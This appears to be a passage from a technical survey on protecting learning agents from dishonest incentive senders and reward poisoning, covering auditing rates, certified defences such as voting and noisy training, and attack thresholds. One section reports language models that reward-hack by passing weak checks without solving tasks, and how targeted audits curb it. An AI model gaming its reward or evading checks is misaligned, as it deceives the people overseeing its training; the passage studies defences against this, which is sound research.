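Suppose a sender in the Escape Room has promised 2 for pulling the lever and considers withholding the payment. If the penalty is 10, equal to the reward for leaving by the door, the auditor has to inspect more than 20% of episodes to deter the sender. If the penalty is 40, inspecting more than 5% is enough.

Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, extend this calculation to claims of different sizes, such as applications for benefits or loans. The auditor checks a claim worth v with probability (v − u)/F, which holds the expected profit from any false claim to u. With a penalty of F = 20 and u = 1, it checks 5% of claims worth 2 and 45% of claims worth 10. Agents entitled to more than 1 then do better by telling the truth. Das and colleagues assume a very large population and audits that always expose a false claim. Their model suits DRIVE better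 than LIO, because agents in DRIVE report rewards that an auditor could compare with the environment's own records, while an incentive in LIO isn't a statement of fact.

Deterrence also depends on the attacker caring about the penalty. An agent that can ignore incoming incentives can also ignore a negative reward from the auditor. A saboteur may accept any loss to make the team fail. Excluding the attacker from the incentive channel works against both, because it doesn't depend on how the attacker responds to penalties.

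If the auditor is a learner too, larger penalties can backfire. Agarwal and colleagues model a solver that may misbehave and an auditor that earns a reward for catching it but bears a cost for each audit. When the solver behaves well, audits stop paying and the auditor checks less, which makes misbehaviour attractive again. In the only equilibrium, when misbehaving pays only if nobody checks, the probabilities are

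audit = (gain from misbehaving) / (difference between reward and punishment)

good behaviour = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) / (reward for a catch + penalty for a false alarm)

The solver's punishment doesn't appear in the second formula. If a catch earns the auditor 5, and an audit and a false alarm each subtract 1 from its reward, the solver behaves well two thirds of the time however severe the punishment. Doubling the difference between the solver's reward and punishment halves the rate of audits but doesn't change how often the solver behaves well. Raising the auditor's reward for a catch to 50 increases good behaviour to 96%. Agarwal and colleagues adjust the rewards during training because learners won't necessarily settle at this equilibrium.

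They tried this with two language models. One wrote code or abstained, and the other tried to write a test that the code would fail. With adjusted rewards, the share of problems with a wrong answer fell from 62% to 29%, while with fixed rewards it stayed near 60%. Each method had only one training run, and on a separate benchmark the model with adjusted rewards solved fewer problems overall than one with fixed rewards because it abstained more. The designer of an incentive auditor could avoid the problem altogether by programming it to inspect a fixed share of episodes, whatever it had found so far.

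### Where to spend scarce audits

Random inspection treats all transfers alike, but some influence learning much more than others. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, studied this in language models that learn to cheat on programming and arithmetic tasks. Their experiments have no hostile sender. The model games its own reward through what the researchers call hacks, answers that pass a simple check without solving the problem.

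The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely. A hack therefore gains most when few other answers in its group pass. With 16 answers per group, the push towards a hack is 3.75 if it is the only one to pass and 0.56 if 12 pass. Li, Wang and colleagues use their budget for a stronger check on the groups with the fewest passes, and check every passing answer in a chosen group. They penalise a caught hack by giving it a reward of 2b − a, where a is the reward for a pass and b is the reward for a failure. In the programming task, a = 3.5 and b = 0.5, so a caught hack receives −2.5.

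They began with a model that cheated in about a quarter of its answers and trained it for 40 steps, with enough budget to check a third of the passing answers. The table gives the share of hacks in the last ten steps, over three runs for each method of auditing:

| What the strong check covers | Hacks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 53% |
| Single answers at random | 46–56% |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% |
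| Groups with the fewest passes first | near zero |

The successful method used about half as many checks as either random method, because fewer answers passed once the cheating stopped. It failed when the budget covered a tenth of the passing answers, with hacks at 40% and 45% in two runs, but worked when it covered a fifth. It also needed the penalty for caught hacks. In single runs that checked eight groups per step and gave caught hacks the same reward as ordinary failures, choosing the groups with the fewest passes left hacks at 46%, no better than choosing groups at random.

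These results depend on a strong check that is always right. Li, Wang and colleagues warn that a check with blind spots would push the model towards whatever the check misses. They used models with 3 and 4 billion parameters and did not test whether cheating returns after longer training.

The principle of checking where a false reward has most influence should carry over to incentives. For a policy-gradient recipient with two actions, a payment c for an action of probability p moves that action's log-odds by c · (1 − p), leaving out the learning rate. A payment of 2 moves them by 1.8 if p is 0.1, but by only 0.2 if p is 0.9. An auditor might therefore start with payments for rarely chosen actions. However, correcting a recipient's reward does not train the dishonest sender, unlike the penalty in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, which trains the model that cheated. A hostile sender that knew the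 rule could also move its fake incentives to frequently chosen actions, so some audits would have to remain random.

### What a central auditor costs the group

Peer incentives are attractive partly because no central party has to run them. An auditor that sees every reward and policy could set the incentives itself. One that only checks amounts against agreed limits would leave the agents more independent but miss attacks that stay within those limits.

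The auditor is also a new target, and if an attacker controls it, honest agents may lose their incentives or be excluded. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (2026) proposes a committee for auditing add-on skills for language models. Members put down a deposit, earn a reward for voting with the majority and lose part of the deposit otherwise. In the paper's analysis of a single round with 20 auditors, honest voting is the only equilibrium, but this assumes that the other 19 vote honestly and that a bribe is worth less than the reward. A small team of learning agents would have to bring in such a committee from outside.

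Central records also expose information that agents might want to keep private. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each entry with its own key, so an auditor can open three disputed entries without reading the rest. That works for individual disputes, but an auditor would have to read many entries to add up a sender's incentives or compare them across actions. A full log would also defeat the purpose of MEDIATE, whose agents agree on the size of their tokens without revealing their proposals.

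Delay matters because recipients keep learning while the auditor works. Bindschaedler and colleagues' recorder publishes a hash after every 100 entries, so at one entry per second, somebody has up to 100 seconds to rewrite recent events. Larger batches reduce overhead but lengthen that window. Recipients could wait for the auditor to approve each episode before updating their policies. They would then not learn from fake incentives that the auditor can recognise, so there would be less to undo, but training would stop whenever the auditor was unavailable.

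## Certificates for learning from poisoned rewards

An audit limits damage only from manipulation that the auditor recognises. A *certificate* is a proved bound on how much a learned policy or its return can change under any manipulation up to a stated size, including manipulation that nobody notices. It doesn't cover larger attacks, or attackers that can do more than the proof assumes.

Some certificates guarantee that the learner's choice in a given state is the one it would have made after training on clean data. Others guarantee that its return stays above a certain number. The regret bounds of algorithms such as BARBAR are looser and guarantee that losses grow slowly as the corruption budget grows. None of these guarantees implies the others. A choice can match the one from clean training and still be poor, and a policy can change in many states without losing any return. Regret bounds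 usually leave out constants, so they don't give a number for a particular trained policy.

### Voting among separately trained policies

Wu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *COPA*, showed how to compute certificates for *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the learner trains on a fixed set of recorded episodes and collects no more. The attacker can insert, delete or replace whole episodes before training starts, and can put any states, actions and rewards in them. The defence has three steps:

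1. A hash of each episode, computed from that episode alone, assigns it to one of u parts of the dataset.
2. An ordinary learning algorithm trains a separate policy on each part.
3. In every state the u policies vote, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. A fixed rule breaks ties.

Inserting or deleting an episode changes one part of the data, and therefore at most one vote. Replacing an episode counts as two changes, because the new episode may land in a different part. A changed vote can move from the winner to the runner-up, so each insertion or deletion shrinks the lead by at most 2.

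Suppose nine policies vote in the Escape Room, seven for the lever and two for the door. After two changes the vote is at worst 5 to 4 and the lever still wins, but a third change could make it 4 to 5. The decision is therefore certified against two changes. Wu and colleagues proved that no better guarantee is possible without knowing more about the learning algorithm.

An attacker that alters only rewards does less damage if the hash ignores rewards. For the Atari games that Wu and colleagues used, the hash adds up the pixel values of an episode's frames, so an episode with false rewards stays in the same part and can change only one vote. The lever would then keep its lead after two episodes were given false rewards, but after only one episode was replaced.

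The defender can use this certificate without having the clean data. If no set of up to K changes to the data at hand would alter a decision, and the clean data is within K changes of that data, then the clean data would have produced the same decision.

Close votes are the easiest to flip, and counting votes over several recent states can make them more robust. In an example with six policies, the vote in the current state is 3 to 3, so poisoning one policy can flip the result. Over the last seven states, the count is 36 to 6. Each poisoned policy can shift at most seven votes, so with two poisoned the count is still 22 to 20 at worst. This works if the right action seldom changes, as in Freeway, where the player mostly walks forward across a road. In Breakout, where the paddle keeps changing direction, counting over four states cut the average score from about 60 to 15, with 50 policies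 and no attack.

Wu and colleagues also certify the return, by searching every course an episode could take if an attacker made K changes. At each state they follow every action that could win the vote, and the lowest return on any branch is the certified lower bound. The search requires an environment without randomness. The number of branches can grow exponentially with episode length, so they stopped at 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout.

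With 50 policies trained by a standard method, decisions survived an average of 17 changes in Freeway but only 2 in Breakout. No decision can survive more changes than half the number of policies, or 25 here. The Freeway dataset had 121,892 episodes, so even a unanimous vote tolerates changes to only about 0.02% of them. Using more policies raises the limit but leaves less data for each. If a dishonest sender transmits a fake incentive in every episode, every part of the data is contaminated and the vote no longer guarantees anything.

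### Adding noise to training

*Differential privacy* is a way of training on sensitive data so that the result reveals little about any one record. The same property limits how much a poisoned record can influence a learner. *Multi-Level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cullen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to certify both actions and returns. The data are again fixed before training. The attacker either corrupts up to r whole episodes during data collection or alters up to r single steps afterwards.

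At each update, the learner draws a random sample of the data, shrinks any gradient that exceeds a set length, and adds random noise in proportion to a number σ. Training therefore produces a random policy. For any set S of policies, the method guarantees that

P(policy from poisoned data is in S) ≤ e^ε · P(policy from clean data is in S) + δ

where δ is a small allowance for failure. More noise lowers ε, and more poisoned records raise it. If all returns lie between 0 and b, the average return J then satisfies

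J_poisoned ≥ e^(−ε) · (J_clean − b·δ)

For example, suppose b = 100, δ = 0.001 and the learner's average return on clean data is 87. If ε is 0.5 for the attack, the poisoned learner's average return is at least 52.7. If ε is 1, the bound falls to 32. Liu and colleagues get their best results with a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which bounds more tightly how ε grows over many updates.

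This method works with random environments and continuous actions, neither of which the COPA search can handle. One test was HalfCheetah, in which a simulated two-legged robot learns to run, with a dataset of 2,000 episodes. Ordinary training on clean data gave an average return of 96.47. Training with noise of σ = 1, 2 and 3 gave 90.5, 87.0 and 83.4. These returns show what the defence costs when nobody attacks, and they are not certified. The certified values for σ = 2 are much lower. Liu and colleagues compared them with the returns under two actual attacks, one that replaced the rewards in some episodes with random numbers and one that reversed their signs:

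| Poisoned episodes | Certified average return | Random rewards | Reversed rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 48.76 | 79.73 | 68.49 |
| 400 (20%) | 23.17 | 75.94 | 60.97 |

Neither attack was designed to defeat this defence, so the gap between the certified and measured returns could be due to a loose bound or weak attacks. The bound also applies to an average over the randomness in training, so a single trained policy can fall below it, although none did in these runs, where the lowest return was 56.39.

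Liu and colleagues report a large improvement over COPA. In Freeway, their certified loss stays below half with 7.17% of episodes poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. Most of this difference comes from the sizes of the datasets. Their Freeway dataset had 976 episodes, so a single episode is 0.1% of the data, and the COPA figure must therefore refer to the much larger original dataset. Counted in episodes, their method tolerates about 70 poisoned episodes in Freeway and 75 in Breakout, compared with about 10 and 16 for COPA.

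The certificates for single actions show a similar pattern. At about the same clean score, the average Freeway action was certified against 58.7 poisoned episodes, compared with 10.1 for COPA, but in Breakout the averages were 7.6 and 6.6.

LIO recipients have no fixed dataset. What a recipient learns from one episode changes how it acts in the next, so a single fake incentive can alter all the data that follow. Certificates for such a learner have to limit the attacker in a way that doesn't depend on a fixed dataset.

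### A limit on each reward

In *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker that changes rewards while the agent learns. The attacker knows the task, sees everything the learner has estimated so far, and can raise or lower each reward by up to Δ, with no limit on the total change. The learner uses *Q-learning*, which keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the discounted return from taking action a in state s, and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

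Zhang and colleagues proved that the estimates eventually stay within Δ/(1 − γ) of their true values. An attacker can therefore narrow the lead of one action over another by at most twice that amount. If *lead* stands for the smallest true advantage of the best action over the runner-up in any state, the learner eventually finds the best policy whenever

Δ < (1 − γ) · lead / 2

This is the margin a per-step cap protects when the task has no time limit and the attacker can both raise and lower rewards.

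They also found that the attacker can force its target policy for all but a finite number of steps if Δ is above (1 + γ)/2 times the largest advantage it has to overturn. In their main example, an agent walks along a corridor of five squares, losing 0.1 per move and earning 1 at the goal, with γ = 0.9. The attacker wants it to walk into the wall at the far end. The agent is safe if Δ is below 0.0069, and the attacker can succeed if Δ is above 0.132.

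The same lead, about 0.139, enters both formulas in this example, so the thresholds differ by a factor of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), or 19. With LIO's γ of 0.99, the factor would be 199. The proofs don't establish what happens between the two thresholds. In simulations, attackers with a Δ of 0.1 still enforced the target policy for most of 100,000 steps, but the learner used a constant learning rate, and the safety theorem requires one that shrinks over time.

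An attack is much faster when the attacker has access to the learner's estimates. With a Δ of 2, Zhang and colleagues lengthened the corridor from 3 to 12 squares. The time to enforce the target grew roughly exponentially with length when the attacker used only the agent's position and move, but in proportion to length when it also used the estimates. Senders in the idealised version of LIO have access to these estimates.

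The certificate guarantees that the learner will eventually recover but sets no deadline, so an attacker may cause heavy losses first. Recovery also requires the learner to keep trying every action in every state, so the certificate depends on an exploration floor. The safe limit is small compared with honest incentives. It is 0.005 per step if the best action leads by 1 and γ is 0.99. The Escape Room's five-step limit would raise the safe limit to about 0.1, a twentieth of what an honest sender may give. The theorem also assumes a fixed environment, but in a group of learning agents, each agent's environment changes as the others learn.

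### Working back from the attack

A learner can do better if it knows how the attacker chooses its changes. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (Banihashem, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) assumes an attacker that knows the true rewards and can change them without limit before the learner sees them. The attacker makes the smallest change, measured by Euclidean distance, that puts its target policy ahead of every other policy by a chosen margin. The learner receives the complete altered reward function at once and knows how actions lead from state to state.

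Because the attacker makes the smallest change that works, it leaves a trace. Any alternative that it had to push down ends up behind the target by exactly the margin. A one-step example with three actions shows how the learner can use this. The attacker wants C to win by 0.1:

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.2 | 0 |
| After the smallest change | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.55 |
| After a larger change | 0.2 | 0.45 | 0.55 |

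In the second row, A trails C by exactly 0.1. If someone tampered with the rewards, the true values must be 0.45 + x for A and 0.55 − x for C, for some x ≥ 0. A learner that picks A half the time and C half the time earns 0.5 whatever x is, and no other policy has a better worst case. Without this defence, the learner would have chosen C and earned 0 under the true rewards.

With several states, the learner looks for single-action departures from the target policy that score lower than it by exactly the margin. The attacker may have made these departures look worse than they are. The learner therefore considers only policies whose scores wouldn't fall if that were so, and picks the one that scores highest under the altered rewards. Banihashem and colleagues proved that this policy's true score is at least its score under the altered rewards, so the learner can compute a guaranteed minimum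 without seeing any true rewards.

The guarantee fails if the attacker changes the rewards more than it needs to. In the third row of the example, the attacker has raised B's reward so that B, instead of A, trails C by exactly 0.1. The learner would mix B and C and calculate that it is guaranteed 0.5, but it would earn only 0.1. The total change is about 1.00 instead of 0.78, which is a small obstacle for an attacker whose incentives cost it nothing.

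The learner also needs an upper limit on the attacker's margin. If the limit is too low, the learner detects no tampering and adopts the target policy. With a high limit, it may abandon a good policy when nobody has tampered with the rewards. For example, if the rewards in the second row were genuine, mixing A and C would give up 0.05 with no benefit.

In simulations on a nine-state navigation task and an 18-state grid, the defence beat the attacker's policy whenever this limit was high enough. On a four-state chain, its true score was 0.03, compared with a best possible score of 0.34. Banihashem and colleagues also added random noise to the rewards, with 100 runs for each noise level. The defence still helped, but noise added after the attack did more harm than noise added before it, because the later noise hid the exact ties. Honest incentives that change as the senders learn could also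 hide them.

### Which tasks can an attacker poison cheaply?

Some tasks resist poisoning even if the learner takes no precautions. Aguilar Escamilla, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Poison Rewards?*, give a test for this in *linear* decision processes, where a list of numbers, called features, describes each action in each state. The reward is a weighted sum of these features, and the probability of reaching each next state is also linear in them.

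The attacker knows the process, watches the learner online, and can replace each reward after seeing the action. It has a target policy, and the attack counts as cheap if two quantities grow more slowly than the number of episodes T: the total change in rewards, and the number of episodes in which the learner departs from the target. The test looks for false weights that meet three conditions:

- In every state that the target policy visits, the target action leads every other action by at least some amount ε.
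- The rewards of the target actions stay the same.
- The weights stay within a size limit.

A standard solver can find the largest possible ε. If this value is positive, the attacker substitutes the false rewards only when the learner departs from the target, and the attack requires little total change to the rewards for the same reason as in the games that Ma and colleagues redesigned. If the value is zero or negative, at least one standard no-regret algorithm, LSVI-UCB, can't be forced to follow the target with so little change.

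A one-step example shows why shared features can stop an attacker from making a learner prefer certain actions. Let action A have the features (1, 0), B have (0, 1) and C have (0.4, 0.4), and let the true weights be 1 and 0. The rewards are then 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.4 for C. An attacker that wants the learner to choose B can pretend that the first weight is −0.5. A then seems to be worth −0.5 and C −0.2, while B keeps its reward of 0 and looks best. An attacker that wants the learner to choose C has to keep C's reward at 0.4, so the weights must add up to 1. At least one weight is then 0.5 or more, so A or B always beats C by at least 0.1.

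This protection also depends on the learner. A bandit algorithm that ignores the features and keeps a separate average for each action could still be led to choose C, because the attacker could lower the rewards for A and B independently.

If every action in every state has its own weight and the attacker can shift each reward by at most Δ, the test gives the same upper threshold that Zhang and colleagues found. A negative result then rules out only attacks that change rewards by a small total amount. The attackers that succeeded below this threshold in the corridor simulations had no limit on the total amount they could change rewards, and neither does a LIO sender.

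Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues also designed an attack for cases where the attacker has to estimate the process during the attack. Under further assumptions about the learner and the states it visits, this attack needs a total change of order T^(3/4).

They tried the test on three simulated control tasks, after training a neural network to find features that make each task approximately linear. The attackers wanted the HalfCheetah robot to run backwards, a car to climb the wrong hill, and a pendulum to stay at a right angle instead of upright. For each task, they collected 100 versions that the test classed as vulnerable and 100 that it classed as robust, with up to 20,000 episodes in each:

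| Task | Vulnerable versions in which the learner adopted the target | Robust versions in which it did not |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 100% | 91% |
| Mountain Car | 98% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 97% | 93% |

The test was therefore wrong about roughly one in ten of the versions it classed as robust. These errors don't contradict the theorem, which applies only to exactly linear processes, but they mean that a favourable result on learned features does not certify the original task as robust.

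The same task could be vulnerable in one version and robust in another because the features differed between training runs. A designer could choose features that resist a particular attack, but the test covers one target policy at a time, so the designer would first have to guess the attacker's target policy.

### Several learners

Attackers can also poison recorded data that several agents learn from. Liu and colleagues cite *Reward Poisoning Attacks on Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by Young Wu and three co-authors, as a study of attacks on rewards alone. The voting certificate extends to such data if all the agents divide the episodes the same way. Inserting or deleting one episode then changes at most one vote for each agent, and the team's joint action withstands as many changes as the least secure agent's decision does. If the four agents in ER(4,3) could withstand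 6, 5, 4 and 1 changes, the joint action would withstand 1. The certificate covers only changes to the data, so it would not protect the team from a member that ignores the vote and stands still.

*Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games* (Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo, 2025) treats the attacker as a player that departs from the algorithm every player is supposed to follow. The players learn online by repeating a one-step game, so there is no dataset to poison. The attacker's corruption Ĉ is the total distance between its strategies and the ones the algorithm recommends. Each round adds at most 2. The honest players don't need to know Ĉ.

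The prescribed algorithm is *optimistic*: it predicts that each action's next payoff will resemble its last. If everybody follows it, strategies change slowly, so the predictions are good and regret stays far below the usual order of √T. Earlier algorithms of this kind also had a √T guarantee against a dishonest opponent, but even a small deviation weakened the guarantee to that level. Tsuchiya and colleagues adjust the learning rate to the changes a player observes, so that the guarantee weakens gradually as deviations grow.

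In a two-player game where one player's gain is the other's loss, the regret of player x is at most of order

√(log m_x · (log(m_x·m_y) + Ĉ_x + Ĉ_y)) + Ĉ_x

where m_x and m_y are the numbers of actions. It also never exceeds the order of √(T · log m_x) + Ĉ_x. Suppose each player has three actions, player x is honest, and the game lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants, the bound on x's regret is 1.6 if y is honest too, 33 if y's corruption is 1,000, and 331 if it is 100,000. No amount of corruption by y can push it above about 1,050.

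A player's own deviations from the algorithm add to its bound in full, but its opponent's appear only under a square root. Tsuchiya and colleagues see this as an incentive to follow the algorithm, though it gives a saboteur no such incentive.

For games with n players and m actions each, the bound is on swap regret. With Ŝ as the total corruption of all players, it is of order

n·m^(5/2)·log T + min(√(Ŝ·(n·m² + m^(5/2))·log T), m·√(T·log T)) + Ĉ_i

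With four players, three actions and a million rounds, the bound on an honest player's swap regret is about 860 if everybody is honest and 1,700 if Ŝ is 1,000, again ignoring constants. The bound stops rising at about 12,000, which one attacker reaches by deviating as far as possible in about 9% of the rounds. That is only 0.012 per round, so the honest players' average swap regret still approaches zero in the long run.

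Low regret doesn't guarantee that the group does well. Players who always defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma have no regret, even though both would do better if both cooperated. The theorems also assume that after each round, players learn the expected payoff of every action they could have taken. A LIO recipient plays a game with several steps and sees only the reward for the action it took.

A fake incentive corrupts the payoffs that a player observes, not the strategies of the others. Tsuchiya and colleagues extend their framework to false payoffs and prove several matching lower bounds. A simple upper bound holds for any learning algorithm. If the payoffs observed in round t are wrong by at most c_t, a comparison between two strategies is wrong by at most 2c_t. Therefore

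true regret ≤ regret calculated from the observed payoffs + 2 · Σ_t c_t

The same holds for swap regret, so a recipient with no swap regret keeps its protection if the total error grows more slowly than T. Errors that total 1,000 over a million rounds add at most 0.002 to the regret per round. But a sender that falsely adds 2 to one action's payoff in every round makes the last term 4T, which is more than any player could lose in a game with payoffs between −1 and 1. As with the bandit bounds, the true payoffs have to include honest incentives, or those would count as errors too.

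## What a certificate for incentives between learners would have to prove

The certificates for poisoned rewards assume a fixed dataset, a fixed environment or a repeated one-step game. As of late 2026, no published theorem appears to give such a guarantee for agents that reward one another while they learn. The closest result, by Collina and colleagues, covers several learners facing one manipulator. It shows that the manipulator gains nothing in the long run by changing its strategy over time, but it sets no minimum for what the learners earn. The manipulator also has less information than in LIO, because it sees only how likely each learner is to take each action.

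### The missing theorem

Suppose N agents train for E episodes and k of them are dishonest. A manipulation strategy σ decides, from everything the dishonest agents have seen so far, which moves they make and which incentives they send. Let S be the set of all such strategies that respect the agreed caps, and let J_i(e, σ) be the expected environment return of honest agent i in episode e. The certificate would be a number ℓ such that

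(1/E) · Σ_e J_i(e, σ) ≥ ℓ for every σ in S

A certificate for the group would replace J_i with the sum over all honest agents.

This is too easy to satisfy on its own. An agent that ignores every incentive and never leaves the start earns 0 in the Escape Room against any attacker. The theorem must therefore also prove that, when nobody is dishonest, the same learning rule under the same caps reaches a total return that the agents can't reach without incentives.

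The game limits how high ℓ can be, and no defence of the incentive channel can raise that limit. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the recipient can get at most −2 against a partner that always defects. In ER(4,3), one agent that refuses to move holds the other three to a total of 0, though four honest agents could earn 7.

For the statement to mean anything, the designer also has to fix the number of dishonest agents, which requires control over who joins, and how the honest agents learn. This includes how honest agents set their own incentives, because an attacker's moves also influence what honest senders learn to pay. What the senders know matters too, in a way that depends on how the recipient learns. Keeping the recipient's payoffs secret protects some no-regret learners, but *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* cites a 2023 result suggesting that a sender can still learn to steer a recipient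 with low *adaptive* regret, meaning low regret over every stretch of the game.

### An exact certificate for the Prisoner's Dilemma

In the game without memory that Yang and colleagues analysed, one can prove a certificate in a few lines. Let θ be the recipient's probability of cooperating and s the size of its learning step. Each update changes θ by

s · (η_C − η_D − 1)

where η_C and η_D are the incentives for cooperating and defecting. Suppose the recipient discards negative incentives and counts at most b. Then η_C − η_D is at most b, and if b is below 1, every update lowers θ by at least s · (1 − b) until it reaches zero. This holds for any sequence of incentives, even from a sender that knows the recipient's parameters.

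Cooperating lowers the recipient's payoff by 1 per round whatever its partner does, so its expected loss in a round is θ. With θ starting at 0.5, s = 0.01 and b = 0.5, the recipient stops cooperating after at most 100 updates. If there is one round per update, it loses at most 25.25 in total compared with always defecting. It would lose 12.75 without any incentives, so manipulation adds at most 12.5 to its loss, however long training lasts.

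The same proof rules out cooperation through honest incentives. Under a cap below 1, an honest sender can't make η_C − η_D exceed 1 either, so both agents end at −2 instead of −1.

Raising the cap above 1 admits both senders that cooperate and senders that defect. Suppose the sender gives the recipient a reward of 1.5 for cooperating. The recipient's θ then rises by 0.5s per update, whether the sender cooperates or defects. But the recipient ends up with an environment reward of −1 if the sender cooperates and −3 if it defects. Because the incentives are identical in both cases, no rule based only on their amounts can accept one sender and refuse the other.

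With more senders, a suitable cap can exist. Suppose defecting still earns 1 more than cooperating, m honest senders want the recipient to cooperate, and k dishonest ones can pay for either action. A cap of c per sender prevents the dishonest ones from buying cooperation by themselves if kc is below 1. As in the Escape Room, the honest ones can outbid them if (m − k) · c is above 1. Both conditions can be met whenever m is more than 2k. For example, c = 0.75 works with three honest senders and one dishonest one.

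The proof also fails once agents can react to earlier rounds, as they could in Yang and colleagues' experiments. A partner that copies the recipient's last move gives the recipient 2 extra points in the next round for cooperating, or 1.98 after discounting. That is more than the 1 point the recipient loses by cooperating, so it gains even without an incentive. An attacker could teach cooperation this way and then defect until the recipient unlearns it. A certificate therefore has to cover the attacker's moves as well as its incentives, and the 2026 attack by Li and colleagues already combines the two.

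### No clean reward to return to

Certificates for poisoned data compare the learner with one trained on clean data. With peer incentives, correcting the manipulated incentives would not produce clean data, because without the attacker the recipient would have behaved differently and the honest senders would have learned to send different amounts.

A trusted reference signal would help. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this for a learner that takes feedback from several evaluators and gives less weight to those whose feedback strays from the reference. Let σ now stand for the reference's average error. Truthful feedback lies σ from the reference on average, while feedback that is off by δ on average lies at least δ − σ from it. A dishonest evaluator can therefore keep its weight only if δ is at most 2σ.

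An incentive has no true amount that such a reference could report. Even if the agents agreed on an amount, an average error of 0.5 would allow a bias of 1, which is as large as the advantage of defecting in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Senders that adapt

An attacker that poisons a dataset finishes before training starts, whereas a sender can wait to see what the recipient has learned. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (Kocabay, Yalçın and Akkuş, 2026) studies a player that exploits a UCB learner without falsifying any rewards. As in a free-fall contract, one of the learner's actions first gives high rewards and then low ones, here because the player changes its own play. For example, if the action gives 0.9 per round for 300 rounds and then 0.2, its average reward stays above an alternative action's 0.5 for 400 more rounds, ignoring UCB's exploration bonus.

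Kocabay and colleagues tested this in a game built to meet their theorem's conditions, with five runs of 200,000 rounds. The manipulator, which returned to its best fixed strategy once the learner escaped, finished about 55,000 points ahead of a player that used the fixed strategy throughout. When the learner tested for sudden changes in its rewards, it escaped after three rounds and the manipulator finished 527 points behind that player. The manipulator still exploited a learner using EXP3, an algorithm designed for adversarial rewards, with an average advantage of about 83,000 points that varied widely. The manipulation needs a suitable game, since in randomly generated games the manipulator did worse on average than the fixed strategy.

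A certificate therefore has to cover whole sequences of incentives, not just each one separately.

### More than one equilibrium

When a game has several equilibria, a brief manipulation can cause a permanent loss. In a Stag Hunt with two hunters, suppose that hunting stag together earns each of them 5, hunting hare earns 1 and hunting stag alone earns nothing. Hunting stag is then worthwhile if the partner does so with a probability above 0.2. If both hunters start with a 0.25 probability of hunting stag and follow exact gradients, they learn to hunt stag together. But if a third agent pays each of them 0.5 whenever they choose hare, the threshold rises to 0.3 and both drift towards hare. Once both probabilities are below 0.2, the third agent can stop paying and the hunters will still end up hunting hare, each earning 1 per round instead of 5.

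The loss therefore doesn't shrink towards zero as the attack gets smaller, and a useful bound has to depend on where the learners start. If both hunt stag with probability p at first and payments for hares total at most c, they still learn to hunt together whenever

c < 5p − 1

At p = 0.5, that allows any c below 1.5. Honest payments for hunting stag only help, so, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a cap can protect the hunters without blocking cooperation.

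### Changes that spread between learners

An incentive given to one agent changes its behaviour, which changes what every other agent experiences. A proof that follows these effects step by step quickly becomes useless. If the gap between attacked and unattacked policies can grow by 1% per update, it can be about 21,000 times as large after 1,000 updates. LIO teams need more than ten thousand episodes in some games. The effects fade only if something pulls the learners back, as the single equilibrium does in the games that Yao and colleagues studied.

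Useful bounds are hard to get even for one agent that has finished learning. Some certificates guarantee such an agent a minimum return when an attacker distorts what it observes. According to *CAMP in the Odyssey* (2025), this guaranteed return drops rapidly to zero as the allowed distortion grows. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) reports that training agents to avoid risk generally raises the guaranteed return, but too much caution lowers it.

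### Guaranteeing only the environment reward

A recipient can protect its environment reward without judging any incentive if it has a safe policy to fall back on. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting never earns less than −2. The recipient could learn from incentives as usual but keep a running total of its environment reward, and defect permanently if the total falls more than L below −2 per round. A single round can widen the shortfall by at most 1. After T rounds the total is therefore at least

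−2T − L − 1

whatever the sender does. Two honest agents that cooperate earn −1 each per round and never trigger the rule, provided L is large enough to cover one-sided cooperation early in training. An attacker can still take back what the recipient gained from earlier cooperation, because those gains raise the total.

The recipient can do better by watching its partner's moves. If it cooperates in a share x of rounds and its partner in a share y, its average environment reward is

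−2 − x + 2y

A recipient that keeps x equal to y earns −2 + y. That is at least −2 against any partner and −1 with one that always cooperates, so this rule combines safety with cooperation. To follow it, the recipient defects when it has cooperated more often than its partner and cooperates when it has cooperated less often.

Collina and colleagues proved a general test for whether several learners that randomise independently can achieve a target of this kind. The target is a convex set of average outcomes, each of which may consist of several measurements. For every way of weighting the measurements, the learners must have strategies that keep the weighted outcome within the target's limit, whatever the manipulator does. If they do, they can bring the average outcome to within order 1/√T of the target after T rounds.

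Guaranteeing environment reward does not work when one role loses reward and only incentives make up for it. Over 20,000 honest episodes of the Escape Room, the agent at the lever would earn 20,000 less environment reward than if it had stood still, so any L below 20,000 would end the cooperation.

Contracts that commit agents to particular actions have the same weakness. In *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) let learning agents sign such contracts with each other, and these agents outperformed ordinary learners in a simple model of economic competition. But an agent agrees to such a contract only if the promised actions benefit it under the original rewards, so an agent in Cleanup would never agree to clean the river.

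### Binding contracts on rewards

*Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) proposed contracts that transfer reward instead. Before the game, one agent proposes a rule for who transfers reward to whom in each state and for each action. The transfers must sum to zero, and any agent can veto the proposal. If all accept, the environment makes the transfers automatically, and the agents remain free to choose their actions.

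In the Prisoner's Dilemma, they consider a contract under which a defector pays the other player 1.5. The row player's rewards become:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | −1 | −1.5 |
| Defect | −1.5 | −2 |

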